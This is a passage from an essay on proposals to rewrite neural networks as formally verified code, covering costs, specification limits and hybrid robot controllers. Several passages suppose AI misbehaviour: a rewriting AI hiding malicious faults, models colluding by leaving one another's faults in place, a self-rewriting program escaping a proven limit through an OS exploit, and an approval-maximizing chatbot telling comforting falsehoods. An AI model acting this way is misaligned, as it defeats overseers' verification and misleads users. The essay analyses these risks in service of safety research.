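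Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people usually build large programs from many small functions, which they can verify separately and then combine. But people structure code that way deliberately. A program extracted from a network would start with the network's structure, and could be as hard to follow as the Transformer Program for ranking symbols.

An AI could reorganise the extracted code into cleaner modules, but each change might alter the program's behaviour, and small errors can add up. Engineers can prove that a reorganised function still meets its specification if it has one. Otherwise, they can only compare the new version with the old on many inputs.

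### The price of a rewrite

Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, and suggest that verified code could even be more efficient. Their evidence is that neural networks do worse than traditional methods at basic tasks such as estimating values between a few known points, which are much simpler than writing a legal argument. The text games in *AutoHarness* show that a program can be much cheaper to run when it can do the whole task. A rewrite that still needs billions of stored associations would save much less, and might run more slowly than the network because current chips are built for the dense arithmetic that networks use.

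A rewrite could also lose abilities that nobody thought to test. Developers would face this risk again with each new model, and a company that waited for the rewrite would fall behind one that released the network as it was. Tegmark and Omohundro propose making proof compulsory. They compare this to the approval of new medicines, except that hardware would enforce the rule automatically by blocking unproved code. All the makers of powerful chips would have to agree to this, which is politically harder than getting one company to rewrite its own model.

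Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, raises the opposite concern, about what could happen if the rewrite succeeds. If researchers could put the algorithms of advanced systems into a form people understand, they could also use those algorithms to build more powerful systems. Mayer supports some work on the idea but thinks researchers should keep it secret as soon as it begins to succeed.

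### Trusting the AI that writes the code

Rewriting a frontier system would be far too much work for people, so another AI would have to do it. If that AI had a hidden fault, it could pass the fault on to the code, and reading the code would not reliably reveal it. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write innocent-looking code that did something malicious, and a capable model could presumably do the same across millions of lines.

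Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nobody needs to trust the author of a proof, because a small checker can test every step. This is the best feature of their plan, but the proof covers only what the specification includes. For example, if the specification requires only that a backup program copy every file to a second disk, a program that also sends the files to a stranger still meets it.

Developers could ask several different AIs to rewrite the same network independently, then investigate every input for which the programs give different outputs. This would probably expose a fault in only one of the programs if a test input triggered it. But models trained on similar data may miss the same faults, and models that recognise one another's work might leave the same fault in place.

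### A clear program with a harmful aim

Suppose the rewrite of a chatbot ends with this function:

```python
def choose(replies):
    return max(replies, key=predicted_approval)
```

This program picks the reply that the user is most likely to approve of. The code is short, correct and easy to read, but it will give users a comforting falsehood whenever they prefer one to the truth. Decompilation still helps, because a reviewer can see what the program maximizes and object to it. In most systems, though, the details would be inside `predicted_approval`, which might be a table with billions of entries. The harmful part of the objective could then be in that data, and a reviewer who read only the code would miss it.

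Mayer adds that a proof can fail to protect people even when the specification is right. If a program proven to stop within one day can rewrite itself, perhaps by exploiting a fault in the operating system, the new version may keep running, because the proof holds only if the program and the computer stay as described. Tegmark and Omohundro want verified hardware and operating systems partly for this reason. Verified hardware would not address Mayer's more basic objection, which is that nobody knows how to specify that a program must not kill people, since the specification would have to define a person in terms the program can use.

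### Whether labour is still the bottleneck

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, producing verified software took too much skilled work for most large projects. They cite seL4, an operating system core whose verification they say took "gargantuan effort". By late 2026, producing verified software took much less skilled work, at least for short programs like those in Serbanuta and colleagues' tests.

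Writing controllers has also become easier. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of simulated environments ranging from StarCraft battles to simple robots. Codex wrote control programs that matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with far less practice, and for some tasks it needed no trial runs. This method requires the environment's source code, which exists for a game but not for a hospital or a busy street.

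Decompiling the weights has not become easier to the same extent. Hayes and colleagues paid about 9 cents for each of their attention-head programs, so they could easily have afforded a hundred times as many. The programs fell short because many did not match their heads and they described only where a head attends. More labour would help researchers test ideas, but they still lack a method for turning an ordinary language model into modules and a reliable way to tell whether the modules are the right ones.

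Labour is therefore no longer the main obstacle where a computer can check the result, as it can with a proof or a game score. For the perception and judgement inside a frontier system, the harder problem is defining a correct rewrite. Coding agents can't solve that just by working faster, although they may help people write better specifications.

### Code around a neural core

A more modest plan is to rewrite only the functions that matter most for safety and leave the rest as a network. Weng proposes this division for robots. Small networks would recognise objects and estimate where they are, while ordinary code would handle rules, safety limits and recovery from mistakes. A language model would work more slowly in the background, studying failures and revising the code. Engineers could test each revision before the robot used it.

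Parts of this design already exist. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes systems in which a language model writes the program that controls a robot. One of them, Code-BT, turns the program into a behaviour tree, which lists the actions the robot may take and the conditions for each. In such systems, the model can suggest anything, but the code limits what the robot can do.

The protection is only as good as the information the code receives. Suppose a robot arm's controller gets people's positions from a network and slows the arm whenever one of those positions is within a metre. Engineers can prove that the controller obeys this rule. But if the network fails to detect a person, the arm will move at full speed near them even though the controller is obeying the rule. A limit on the force of the motors is safer, because the controller can measure force directly, without relying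 on the network.

Hybrid systems also protect less as the core becomes more general. Code can limit whom an AI assistant emails, how many messages it sends and how much money it spends, but it can't determine whether a permitted message is honest, because nobody has managed to write that kind of judgement as code.

Developers can also apply the original proposal to one function at a time. For example, they could use a powerful network to discover a better way to schedule trains, have it write the method as a program, prove that the program never sends two trains onto the same stretch of track at once, and then run the railway with the program and without the network. This is close to Tegmark's rocket example, and it doesn't require anyone to explain how the network found the method.
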